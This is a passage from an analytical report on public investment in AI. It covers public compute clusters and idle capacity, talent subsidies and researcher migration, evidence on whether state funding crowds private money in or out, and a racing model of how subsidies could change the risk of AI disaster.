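Europe's AI factories are also much smaller than the gigafactories. EuroHPC has selected 19 factory sites, along with 13 "antennas" that give other regions access to the factories. CNAS lists a budget of $97 million for one planned site, a health-focused factory in the Spanish region of Galicia. At Colossus's price of about $35,000 per chip, this would buy fewer than 3,000 chips, even if none of it went on buildings, staff or support.

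At the same price, the hardware for a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would cost $3.5 billion, and newer chips would cost more. The EU could pay at most about $600 million of that. Warso and Keseru write that EuroHPC's total EU budget is capped at €4.12 billion, which also has to pay for ordinary supercomputers and AI factories. Whether Europe gets several gigafactories therefore depends mostly on member states and private investors.

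### Idle machines

Completed clusters can go largely unused, and the best-known case is in China. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese data centres were using only around 20% to 30% of their capacity, after local governments had backed far more of them than the market needed. RAND reported that developers such as ByteDance and Baidu were complaining of a chip shortage at about the same time.

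Computing power can be in shortage and surplus at the same time because it isn't all interchangeable. A small centre in a remote province may have the wrong chips for a developer in Beijing, or the connections between its chips may be too slow for training. Software is another obstacle. RAND found in 2025 that Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's software were still immature, and that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei's chips.

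The result of the training formula falls in proportion to the share of chips in use. If customers rent only a quarter of a 10,000-chip centre, and the rented chips reach 40% of their top speed, the centre does about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, compared with 3 × 10²⁵ if every chip were rented. An analyst who counted all the installed chips would overestimate the centre's output by a factor of four.

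China's National Integrated Computing Network is meant to pool public and private data centres so that customers can use spare capacity elsewhere. This could work well for jobs that split easily, such as answering many users' questions. It would help much less with training a frontier model, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, which is hard across separate sites with different chips. Better networking equipment could fix part of this, and Pilz and colleagues put the cost of an upgrade at 10% to 20% of a system's total cost, but it wouldn't make the chips compatible or bring the sites closer together.

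### Subsidies that don't appear as clusters

Some Chinese authorities give companies vouchers towards the cost of computing. If a startup uses one to rent chips from a private cloud company, the government pays part of the bill, but the chips still count as private in every dataset of clusters.

India's programme shows how large this hidden support can be. If an H100 costs 200 rupees an hour, the IndiaAI Mission's 1,100 crore rupees of computing subsidies would pay for 55 million hours, or about 6,300 chips running for a year. That is more chips than Isambard-AI has, but a count of public clusters would not include them.

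Electricity subsidies are even harder to see. Suppose a local government cut the price of power by 0.2 yuan per kilowatt-hour for a data centre the size of Huawei's in Inner Mongolia. If the computers ran at full power all year, they would use about 1.5 billion kilowatt-hours, so the discount would be worth about 300 million yuan (roughly $42 million). The site would still appear as private, with no sign of the subsidy.

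Vouchers and cheap power also affect who gets to use the computing. Officials or a scientific committee usually decide which projects get time on a public cluster, whereas a company with a voucher chooses the machine and often the project. Cheap power mainly helps whoever owns the data centre, and the government may get no say in what runs there.

### Which public machines could train a frontier model?

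The table applies the training formula to some of the largest public machines, assuming one project uses the whole machine at 40% utilisation. The gigafactory is a hypothetical one with 100,000 Blackwell chips.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Operations in 90 days | Time to match Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (UK) | 5,400 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 7 years |
| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | 6,100 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 years |
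| Frontier (US) | 14,600 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 years |
| JUPITER (Germany) | 24,000 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 20 months |
| El Capitan (US) | 44,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 11 months |
| A European gigafactory | 250,000 | 7.8 × 10²⁶ | 2 months |

None of the five existing machines could train a model at today's largest scale in a reasonable time. El Capitan comes closest, but it would need nearly a year to match a run from 2025, and the US government built it to maintain nuclear weapons. The others divide their time among many projects, so a 90-day run on a whole machine would mean turning away almost all its other users. They could still train useful models, because training methods have improved since 2023 and a run on the scale of GPT-4's would now produce a better model than GPT-4.

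The planned machines are more serious candidates. Solstice would have about the same capacity as the hypothetical gigafactory, and either could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months. But if the fivefold annual growth continues, a gigafactory that opened in 2028 would have far less capacity than the largest private sites. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data centre to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

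China's public machines are harder to assess because the published data omit their names and exact sizes. The Chinese systems known in March 2025, public and private, had a combined 110,000 to 190,000 H100-equivalents. The real total was probably five to ten times as high, so a large state system could be missing from the data.

Stargate UAE, which G42 owns, is the state-linked site most likely to train a frontier model. Epoch AI projects that it will have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028. But Epoch lists OpenAI as the user, so the site will add to a private American company's capacity rather than give Abu Dhabi's researchers their own frontier cluster.

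Existing public machines are large enough to be very useful for research and safety testing, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it. Kimi K3, the Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 2.8 terabytes if each parameter uses one byte. That would fit in the memory of about 35 H100s, or perhaps 50 with room for the calculations. Isambard-AI could therefore run around 100 copies at once, enough for researchers to test the model's behaviour on a large scale, retrain parts of it or study how it works internally. Its operators would have to set aside time for this work, because safety researchers compete with other users for the same chips. Even with more public chips, researchers would need permission from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to examine the weights of their closed models.

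## How is public investment in AI talent measured?

Governments fund AI students and university researchers, and some offer scientists money to move from abroad. Reports on "AI talent" often combine this spending with the number of researchers in a country. The two can differ widely because a country can lose most of the people its government trains and gain researchers trained elsewhere. Analysts therefore have to separately track training money, recruitment subsidies, and the number and movement of researchers.

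### Training budgets and grants

Budgets seldom show how much a government spends on training people in AI. For example, China's two largest funders of basic research, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the National Natural Science Foundation of China, allocated 170 billion and 42.8 billion yuan respectively to such research in 2023, according to Luong. Those sums cover every science and pay for equipment as well as people.

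American grant records identify AI awards, worth $15.9 billion over twelve years, but don't show how much of each award paid for students. The EU's estimate for skills is large, but most of it is the pay of specialists who are already working.

Julia Lane, an economist who served on the task force that planned America's national AI research resource, objects to measuring AI talent by counting new PhDs, because many of them may contribute little to the field. She would rather track the experts who attend AI conferences, according to *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (Orrell, 2025).

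### Following students from grants to jobs

Payroll records can show whom a grant paid. *Building better intelligence about investments in artificial intelligence*, by Lane, Owen Smith and Weinberg, describes UMETRICS, a database of such records from more than 80 American campuses. These campuses account for about 41% of federal research spending at universities. The Institute for Research on Innovation & Science (IRIS) at the University of Michigan runs the database.

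A pilot project in Ohio joins these records to employment data. The Social Science Research Council's *Assessing the Impacts of NSF/TIP Investments on Regional Firms and Jobs* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. Machine learning models pick out the grants and papers that concern AI.
2. University records identify everyone who worked on those grants, including students and technicians.
3. Ohio's employment records show which employers later hired them.
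4. Researchers then describe the whole workforce of those employers.

Lane and her co-authors found 3,143 lead researchers who had grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and had presented at major AI conferences. Payroll data linked these researchers to more than 46,000 other people, about 30,000 of them students and trainees. Many of these people may never publish a paper or file a patent, so a count of authors would miss them.

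IRIS (2024) uses Ohio's unemployment insurance records, which don't cover jobs in other states. This is a weakness for tracking frontier AI because about 85% of the jobs that leading American AI laboratories advertise are in San Francisco. An Ohio graduate who joined OpenAI there would disappear from the data. The NSF is spending $10 million to extend the project to New Jersey and then to ten more states, but the data still won't cover San Francisco jobs unless California is one of them.

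The results also depend on who counts as an AI worker. In 2024 Texas applied a new industry code for AI and found 298 firms with 1,021 workers. Lane and colleagues estimate that AI research investments affect more than 36 million American workers. This 35,000-fold difference is too large to come only from comparing one state with the whole country. The larger figure covers whole industries where some businesses employ AI researchers, so it could include a nurse who has never used AI.

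The pilot's findings on pay need similar care. In Cincinnati's health and social care sector, people at "AI-exposed" organisations earn 2.12 times as much as other workers. An organisation is AI-exposed if it has hired at least one person with a background in AI research. A large hospital is more likely to have hired such a person than a small care home, and it probably paid better already. The Social Science Research Council calls the pilot's results descriptive and leaves estimates of cause and effect to later work.

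### What recruitment subsidies bought in China

China's Young Thousand Talents programme offered early-career scientists abroad a tax-free payment of 500,000 yuan and start-up grants of 1 to 3 million yuan, according to Times Higher Education's *China’s Young Thousand Talents fails to attract ‘top’ scientists*. For 399 recruits, that totals 0.6 to 1.4 billion yuan. The upper figure would equal the national AI fund's single investment in Kling AI. The full public cost was probably higher, because local governments have their own schemes. Beijing's city government launched several between 2008 and 2014, according to *The Evolution of China’s Foreign Talent Policy*.

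The effects of a talent programme are difficult to measure. Chinese talent awards tend to go to people who already have titles and funding, a pattern that *How Does the Chinese Government Select and Funding High-Level Talents* calls cumulative advantage. If analysts simply compared winners with everyone else, they would credit the award with success that came before it.

Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful*, used better comparisons. To see whom the programme attracted, they compared scientists who accepted offers in the first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013, with 73 who declined. SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, a brief from a Stanford research centre, gives these figures for the period before anyone returned:

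| | Accepted (399) | Declined (73) |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Had a faculty post overseas | 14% | 89% |
| Annual research grants, in 2010 dollars | $4,439 | $30,365 |

The recruits were in the top 15% of U.S.-based early-career researchers with Chinese surnames. But the offer mostly appealed to people who didn't yet have a faculty job abroad.

Shi and his co-authors matched each returnee with scientists who had a similar education and early record but stayed in universities abroad. After the move, the returnees published 27% more papers than their matches and 2.4 times as many as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory. That ratio fell to 1.4 after the researchers controlled for funding and team size, so these two factors seem to account for about 70% of the extra last-authored papers.

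That doesn't count against the programme, since money was part of the offer. But the same grants might have done as much for young scientists who had never left China. The study can't test this because its comparison groups were all overseas. It also covers science and engineering in general, and a count of papers is a poor guide to someone's ability to help build a frontier model.

Recruits can also help colleagues who received no subsidy. In a 2026 working paper, Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou tracked authors in elite chemistry, physics and life science journals. SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports that the number of scientists returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. When local scientists first wrote a paper with a returnee, a citation-based measure of their research quality rose by about 8% that year and 15% after three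 years. A study that followed only the recruits would miss this benefit. But many of these scientists may have returned without a subsidy, so the benefit can't all be attributed to the talent programmes.

### Movement between countries

Author and inventor records show where researchers work, regardless of who paid for their training. Stanford HAI uses data from the company Zeki, which identifies people outside China from their papers, datasets and models. In 2025 the data included 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. Switzerland had the most per capita, with 110 per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States.

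Fewer of these people are changing countries. Net movement into the United States (arrivals minus departures) fell by 92%, from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These figures are 12-month rolling averages, almost certainly of monthly counts of people, because all the 2025 figures are multiples of one-twelfth. On that reading, the annual net gain fell from about 3,900 people to 312. Saudi Arabia, which is spending heavily on AI, had a net gain of about 37.

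Arrivals and departures are both falling, and Stanford HAI concludes that researchers are increasingly staying within their own country or region. It also describes India as becoming a net absorber of talent. India still had the largest net outflow in 2025, at about 200 people, but the description could be accurate if that outflow is shrinking.

The data may exaggerate the slowdown. They show a move only once a researcher publishes under a new affiliation, so some people who moved in 2025 may not appear yet, and those who join secretive laboratories may never appear. The data also omit China, which is a bigger problem because the movement of researchers between China and the United States matters so much for frontier AI.

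### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications, to look up the past institutions of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. Of the 201 with known institutions, 111 (55%) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese ones. Another 49 (24%) had had an American affiliation, 31 of them for just one year.

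A Hoover Institution update in June 2026 covered seven papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors whose affiliations were known, 145 (53.5%) had only Chinese affiliations. Among those who had moved between countries, about 70% ended up in China.

The individual histories are less reliable than the headline result. The list of American institutions includes a children's hospital, a fuel cell company and ORCID, an organisation that issues identification numbers to researchers. These are unlikely affiliations for DeepSeek's staff, and OpenAlex has probably confused some staff with other people of the same name. Such errors would make the group look more international than it is. But OpenAlex takes affiliations from publications, so it would miss somebody who took a master's degree abroad without publishing, which would make the group look less international. Some authors also aren't researchers,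 since the paper on DeepSeek's V3 model credits 30 people for data annotation and 17 for business and compliance.

Even with these errors, the study is good evidence that China can train most of a leading laboratory's staff at home. The institutions with the most DeepSeek authors are the Chinese Academy of Sciences and universities such as Peking and Tsinghua, all of which are public. DeepSeek therefore benefited from decades of state spending on education that no AI budget would include.

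### What job advertisements add

Job advertisements show which skills laboratories lack. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers advertisements from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. ByteDance wanted engineers who could program Nvidia chips, but for another post it preferred people who knew Chinese alternatives such as Huawei's Ascend. A government that wants its developers to use domestic chips may therefore need to train people to program them.

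Chinese laboratories also ask for less experience than American ones, an average of 1.6 years compared with 5.5. Part of the gap comes from counting campus recruitment as requiring no experience. The Chinese average rises to 3.4 years when only advertisements that state a number are included. Wu and colleagues partly attribute the gap to the government, which presses universities to find jobs for graduates through campus recruitment. This state support for talent costs little and does not appear in any AI budget.

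An advertisement doesn't show whether the company hired anyone, or who had paid for that person's training.

### Which government gets the credit?

Suppose India pays for a student's first degree and an NSF grant pays for her doctorate in Ohio. She then spends two years testing models at a publicly funded AI safety institute in Britain before joining a private laboratory in San Francisco.

| Record | What it would show about her |
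|---|---|
| Indian education budget | Part of the cost of a degree, with no link to AI |
| UMETRICS | Her work on the NSF grant |
| Ohio wage records | Nothing after she leaves for Britain |
| Author and inventor records | Her moves, if she publishes in each country |
| The British institute's accounts | Two years of salary |
| The laboratory's job advertisement | A vacancy |

Three governments paid for her skills, and a private company now employs her. If each government counted her as a result of its own programme, the total would include her three times. Any rule for dividing the credit would be somewhat arbitrary, because nobody knows what she would have done without each payment.

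The same problem affects the argument over DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston describe American institutions as stepping stones for researchers who then strengthen China. But 19 of the 49 researchers with American experience began their careers in China, went abroad and then returned. Chinese institutions trained them first, and the United States benefited from their research while they were there.

Her last move is also hard to score, because her new employer's name wouldn't show what work she does there. Britain's public safety work has lost an experienced tester, but the laboratory might give her safety work and better access to unreleased models, or it might ask her to make its models more capable.

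### Counting publicly trained safety researchers

To learn how many publicly trained researchers work on safety, somebody would need to record three things about each person:

- the public grants or salaries that paid for their training, with dates
- every later employer, including those in other states and countries
- how much of their time in each job goes to safety, under a common definition

UMETRICS has much of the first for the campuses it covers, and state wage records have part of the second, but neither has the third. IRIS's *Expanding the Industries of Ideas* comes closest, with a chart that follows people from AI grants into Ohio industries between 2010 and 2024. One of its grant categories is "Privacy, Trust & Security", but that could include ordinary data protection, and it describes the grant rather than the later job. Someone could leave a security project to design advertising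 software, and the chart would show only a move into the information industry.

A survey could fill much of this gap without tracking everyone. If IRIS surveyed a random 1,000 of the 46,000 people linked to NSF's AI researchers, and 2% said they worked on safety, the estimate would be about 900 people, give or take 400. The survey would have to reach people who had left their state or country. IRIS would also need to define safety work carefully, since a content moderator and someone who tests models for deception might both say yes.

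## Does state money add to AI progress or replace private money?

Whether public money adds to AI progress is a question of additionality:

additionality = outcome with the money − outcome without it

Nobody can observe what a funded company would have done without state money. Researchers estimate it from companies that received none, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely those companies resemble the funded ones.

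Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million of private money on a project, and a government then adds $30 million.

| Private spending after the grant, $ million | Total, $ million | Additional investment, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 0 |
| 85 | 115 | 15 |
| 100 | 130 | 30 |
| 120 | 150 | 50 |

In the top two rows, public money displaces private money, which economists call "crowding out". In the bottom row, the grant attracts private money that would not otherwise have been invested, which is "crowding in". A budget would list the same $30 million in all four cases.

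### How picking winners can look like creating them

Suppose there are 100 startups. Half are strong and will release ten products each, and half are weak and will release two each. A state fund invests in 50 of them, mostly strong ones, but its money has no effect.

| | Strong companies | Weak companies | Products released | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 40 | 10 | 420 | 8.4 |
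| Not funded | 10 | 40 | 180 | 3.6 |

The fund's companies released more than twice as many products as the others, entirely because of which companies its managers chose.

The error can also make the fund's effect look too small. If the fund had backed 40 weak companies and 10 strong ones, and its money had led each to release two more products, the funded companies would average 5.6 products and the rest 8.4. The fund would look useless even though it had added 100 products.

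### Chinese government funds and the companies they choose

Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) probably have the most detailed data on state investment in AI companies, published in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*. They combined two commercial investment databases with Chinese company registration records. Guidance funds often invest through other funds, so the researchers followed the money through up to four layers, until they could link more than 90% of it to companies that make goods or services. The data cover 1,863 government funds with $912 billion in capital by mid-2023.

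By their count, these funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI companies between 2000 and 2023. As with other guidance fund totals, not all of it is budget money. They also defined AI broadly, searching companies' registered descriptions for keywords that include "robotics", "automation" and "big data". The funds backed fewer than 1% of the 1.4 million AI companies on the register. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* incorrectly describes the money as going to all 1.4 million.

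Beraja and colleagues measured each company's output by the software products it had registered. The table shows how far companies with each type of investor were ahead of AI companies without venture capital.

| Lead over companies without venture capital | Government investors | Private investors |
|---|---|---|
| Products before the investment | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Products by the end of 2023, adjusted for age and earlier output | 6.3 | 14.4 |
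| Growth in products, with the same adjustments | about 510 percentage points | about 380 percentage points |

The government funds chose companies that had produced less software. Those companies then grew faster in percentage terms, but they started from a lower base, and the lead of the companies backed by private investors grew much larger in absolute terms. For example, a company that goes from one product to six has grown by 500%, while one that goes from four to sixteen has grown by only 300% but added more than twice as many products.

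The initial gap may also be smaller than it looks. Beraja and colleagues write that privately backed companies had three times as much software, but the threefold difference is between the two leads in the table's first row. In simple averages, companies with any government investor had registered 5.6 software products beforehand, and those with any private investor had registered 7.2. These groups overlap because 4,115 companies had both kinds of investor.

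Among companies that received both government and private investment, the government invested first in about 71%. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had bought shares directly. A direct purchase by a fund from the company's home region was associated with a 21-percentage-point higher chance of later private investment than indirect money from a fund elsewhere. The difference was larger for companies with little software. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors treat the government's choice of a company as useful information and care less about the money itself.

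### What the venture capital study can't prove

The study compares different companies at the end of the period. It adjusts for age, location and earlier software, but not for anything the funds knew that the databases don't record. Beraja and colleagues' results suggest that the funds did know such things. Funds investing in their home region chose companies with about the same earlier output as those chosen by other funds, but their companies went on to release around two more products each. Beraja and colleagues explain that local funds are good at spotting promising companies, which would mean the funds selected companies that were already likely to do well rather than causing their success.

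The 71% figure doesn't show that government money attracted private money either. Government funds may invest when companies are younger, or both investors may have responded to the same good news about a company. The figure also leaves out companies that only the government backed. And a private fund might follow the state into a company for its political connections, which would be crowding in without any gain in technology.

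The $184 billion comes to about $19 million per company. Even if the funds caused the whole lead of 6.3 products, each extra product would have cost around $3 million. This estimate is crude because some products are minor upgrades and many of the companies also make hardware, but it shows why Beraja and colleagues say they need more evidence before judging the returns.

Cheng and colleagues have a better design for studying cause and effect, because they compared cities before and after the 2014 budget law, according to how much each had relied on subsidies. A city with 1% higher subsidies before the law had about 0.35% more private venture deals after it, in addition to its extra government deals. This suggests crowding in, although some of the private deals were joint investments with the government. The law also limited local borrowing, which could itself have affected private investors.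 The gain in patents granted disappeared once they allowed for different trends in each province, but the gain in patent citations remained.

They also find that government funds prefer older and larger companies, which seems to conflict with the finding that the funds choose weaker ones. Both could be true, since an established factory moving into robotics would be old and well capitalised but have little software. Cheng and colleagues also cover all industries, not just AI.

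### Police contracts that came with data

The best evidence that a government has added to AI innovation concerns access to government data. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) studied Chinese facial recognition companies that work for police and other public security agencies. These companies can train their software on street camera footage that they couldn't buy elsewhere. They can then use the software, or what they learned from building it, in products for shops and other businesses.

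To isolate the effect of data, Beraja and colleagues compared only companies that had won public security contracts. They classed a company's first contract as data-rich if the area that issued it had more modern surveillance cameras per person than the median, and as data-scarce otherwise. A comparison with companies that had no such contracts would have mixed the effect of data with other differences, because agencies may choose better companies and a contract also brings money, prestige and contacts.

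They then looked at how each company's output changed after its first contract. Three years later, companies with data-scarce contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products than their earlier output and the industry trend would predict, and companies with data-rich contracts had released about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products, or 20% of the level before the contract, is the estimated effect of the extra data. Data-rich contracts also led to 2.9 more products for government customers, so the public work didn't displace the commercial work.

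This comparison supports a causal reading because it removes the effects of anything all contract winners share. It also removes lasting differences between companies, since each company serves as its own baseline. A difference that appeared at about the time of the contract could still bias the result. If data-rich agencies had picked companies that were already speeding up, those companies' output would have pulled ahead before the contract, but it did not.

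Beraja and colleagues also tested several rival explanations, and the effect survived each test:

- **Money and markets.** They adjusted for the value of the contract, the wealth of the area and the tasks in the contract.
- **Reputation.** They looked only at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract, and so had less to gain from the prestige of another.
- **Connections.** They dropped contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, and then contracts from each company's home province.

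The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. Beraja and colleagues also infer access to data from the number of cameras, without seeing what the agencies handed over. A gain for the companies with contracts may not be a gain for the whole industry, because, as they acknowledge, giving data to chosen companies could discourage others from entering the market.

### Defence research

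Evidence from outside AI covers more countries and longer periods. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines whether government-funded R&D displaces private R&D, using data on 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years and on French companies from 1980 to 2015.

Governments may put research money into industries that are already booming, which would make the money look more effective than it is. To avoid this problem, Moretti and colleagues used changes in defence spending. Suppose aerospace usually gets 40% of a country's defence research budget and textiles get 1%. If the government raises the budget by $10 billion after a terrorist attack, aerospace would be expected to get $4 billion more and textiles $0.1 billion more. The attack had nothing to do with either industry's commercial prospects, so if private research then rises more in aerospace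 than in textiles, the public money is probably the cause.

"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% increase in government-funded R&D led to 5% to 6% more private R&D in the same industry or company. In American aerospace, $3.0 billion of defence research in 2002 led to $1.9 billion of extra private research. The paper estimates that total US private R&D was $85 billion higher than it would have been without defence R&D.

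The effect on productivity was much smaller. American defence R&D rose by a third after the attacks of September 2001, and they estimate that this raised annual productivity growth by only 0.005 percentage points. They also caution that defence research may not be the best way to encourage innovation, since they didn't compare it with other policies.

Some of the benefit goes abroad. For example, more public research in the American chemical industry also raises private research in the German one. So a study of a single country could underestimate what public money adds to research worldwide.

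Moretti and colleagues explain that state money can draw in private money (crowding in) when it pays for a shared fixed cost such as a laboratory, when companies learn from publicly funded work, or when companies have trouble borrowing. State money is more likely to replace private money (crowding out) when specialist engineers are scarce, because public projects then hire people away from private ones. This is a serious concern in frontier AI, where few people have the skills to train the largest models.

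### Small energy grants

The cleanest comparison comes from a US Department of Energy grant programme for small companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many grants a separate office would decide to award. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should therefore be very similar, apart from the grant. Howell (2014) compared these companies in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* and found that an early grant of $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, and its chance of earning revenue from 52% to 63%.

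*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) added census records on jobs and pay. Winners of the early grant could apply for up to $1 million more, but the results for that larger grant were far less impressive.

| Outcome | Early grant, up to $150,000 | Later grant, up to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by citations | Up about 250% | Roughly doubled, with a much smaller effect per dollar |
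| Employees | Up 19% | No clear effect |
| Payroll | Up 29% | No clear effect |
| Revenue | Up 15% | No clear effect |

The later grants had too few applicants for the cutoff method, so Howell compared winners with losers. If the winners were better companies to begin with, even the modest effect on patents is an overestimate.

The early grants helped young and small companies most. Each award a company had already received from the programme reduced the grant's effect on its patents by about 20%. Howell thinks the money helped by paying for prototypes, which let companies show investors that their technology worked. The government's approval seems to have mattered little, because the officials' rankings didn't predict which companies would succeed. Santoleri et al. reached a similar conclusion about European grants, because companies that got an official "quality stamp" but no money did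 no better.

This is the opposite of what Beraja and colleagues suggest for China, where private investors seem to follow the government's choice of company. The difference may be real, since a Chinese company's future depends more on official policy and investors therefore learn more from official approval. But the American and European studies have stronger designs, so the Chinese result is less certain.

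### Evidence of waste and displacement

Public money often adds little when the recipients could have paid for the work themselves. *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) studied subsidies for investment in poorer areas, using changes in the European rules on which areas were eligible. Raising the maximum subsidy by ten percentage points increased manufacturing employment by 10%, but the gain came entirely from small companies, while large companies took the money without increasing their activity.

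Howell's NBER paper *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy* reviews several other disappointing programmes. American states gave tax credits to people who invested in startups. The number of these investments rose by about 18%, but there was no sign of more high-tech startups or jobs. Many of the investors were insiders or relatives who would probably have invested anyway. Awards from both the energy programme and a similar US Air Force programme also seemed to displace private investment at larger companies that won many awards.

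The effect of an award can depend heavily on its terms. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compared conventional Air Force competitions, which specified a product, with open ones, which let companies propose their own ideas. Awards from the open competitions led to more commercial innovation and more military use of new technology. The conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, though they tied companies more closely to the programme.

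China's idle data centres and badly allocated chips belong on the same list, although nobody has measured what would have happened without state money. Wasted spending can also be additional, since a data centre that no private investor would have built is entirely additional even if nobody uses it.

### Do results for small companies apply to frontier developers?

Howell's findings on early grants mostly don't apply to frontier AI developers. The grants worked because the companies were short of money, and frontier developers can raise billions. A $150,000 grant would make no difference to Anthropic, and even $1 billion would be less than 1% of the $131 billion it held in June 2026.

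Chinese developers have less money, but the best-known ones aren't short of investors either. DeepSeek could almost certainly have sold the national AI fund's 0.28% stake to another investor, so the extra investment was probably close to zero. Whatever the fund added would have come from official approval, if that made chips or permits easier to get, for example. RAND notes that state support in China comes on top of tens of billions of dollars from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. The whole national fund is $8.2 billion.

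The defence estimate doesn't apply to frontier AI either, although it covers large companies. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on frontier AI and private companies spend $100 billion. If a 10% increase in government spending raised private spending by 5%, $100 million of public money would draw in $5 billion, which isn't believable. The percentages come from industries where the state pays for a substantial share of research, so they can't be used where it pays for 1%.

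Whether state money adds to AI progress also depends on whether progress is counted for one country or for the world. If a government persuades a developer to build a data centre on its territory instead of in a neighbouring country, the host gains investment without any increase in the world total. Stargate UAE may be partly an example, since OpenAI would probably have looked for the same computing power elsewhere. Public money can also bring forward a project that would have happened anyway. A model arriving a year earlier could still matter a great deal to someone concerned about AI risk, because there would be less time to prepare for it.

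### Where public money could still be decisive

Public support is more likely to add to AI progress when it supplies what a developer can't buy. The footage in the Chinese police contracts is one example, and a government's health records could be another. Access to land and power can also help, because even a developer with plenty of cash may wait years for a grid connection. A government that controls the site and the permits can shorten the wait.

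Chips are probably the most important case in China, because export controls apply however much money a developer has. A developer that wants the best model this year has little reason to use its limited computing time to adapt to weaker domestic chips, even if the whole industry would benefit later. RAND describes this as a trade-off between near-term progress and resilience to sanctions. The state can pay for the long-term work, and it funds companies such as Moore Threads to develop alternatives to Nvidia's software. RAND doubts that even massive support will end the chip shortage soon, so state money may add to what private developers would do, but not by enough.

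In university research, private money produces different results than public money. In the NBER review, Howell describes a study of federal funding cuts at 22 American universities. When funding fell, researchers published less, especially basic research, and their chance of founding a high-tech startup fell by nearly half. Their chance of being an inventor on a patent doubled, partly because companies had replaced some of the federal money and wanted to own the results. Total spending might have changed little even as the research became less open. In AI, a similar shift would affect who can use a new training method and how many researchers are trained to work on one.

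In countries with little private capital for AI, domestic developers may need public money to exist. India's computing subsidies have probably made possible some models that no investor would have funded. These models add to India's capability but do little to advance the frontier.

Private money may not always be this easy to raise. Howell found that the energy grants had a larger effect when venture capital was scarce. If AI share prices collapsed and investors withdrew, state money that would have added nothing a year earlier could keep a developer going. This would take far more money than most current programmes provide, since a developer with commitments like Anthropic's $450 billion for cloud computing would need tens of billions a year.

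## How can state investment raise or lower AI risk?

Public money can make AI more or less dangerous even when it adds little to AI progress. A grant can bring another developer into a race, or pay for a model that anyone can download. Police contracts can make surveillance more effective. Governments can also attach safety duties to their money, or become part-owners of companies they regulate. The evidence for these effects is uneven. Economists have measured the effects of police purchases in China, but most work on racing consists of mathematical models.

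### Racing

If developers expect an enormous reward for building a very powerful AI first, each has a reason to skip precautions that would slow it down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this race with *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

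A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

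*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If that comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions. With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 1, safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

The result changes when all teams know every team's capability. The most capable team then always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a smaller lead means fewer precautions.

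Public money could affect several parts of Armstrong and colleagues' model, though they don't discuss subsidies. The examples below start from two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1. The last two also assume that capabilities are public and that the leader starts 0.4 ahead.

| What the public money does | Change in the model | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds a third team | *n* rises from 2 to 3 | 50% | 67% |
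| Pays for joint work that makes the teams less hostile | *e* falls from 1 to 0.75 | 50% | 33% |
| Helps the second team to catch up | The lead falls from 0.4 to 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| Helps the leader to pull away | The lead rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 60% | 40% |

If a rival's announced budget convinces the leader in AI development that the rival is close behind, the leader has a reason to cut safety. Governments often announce far more than they spend, so an announcement could raise the risk even if the money never arrives.

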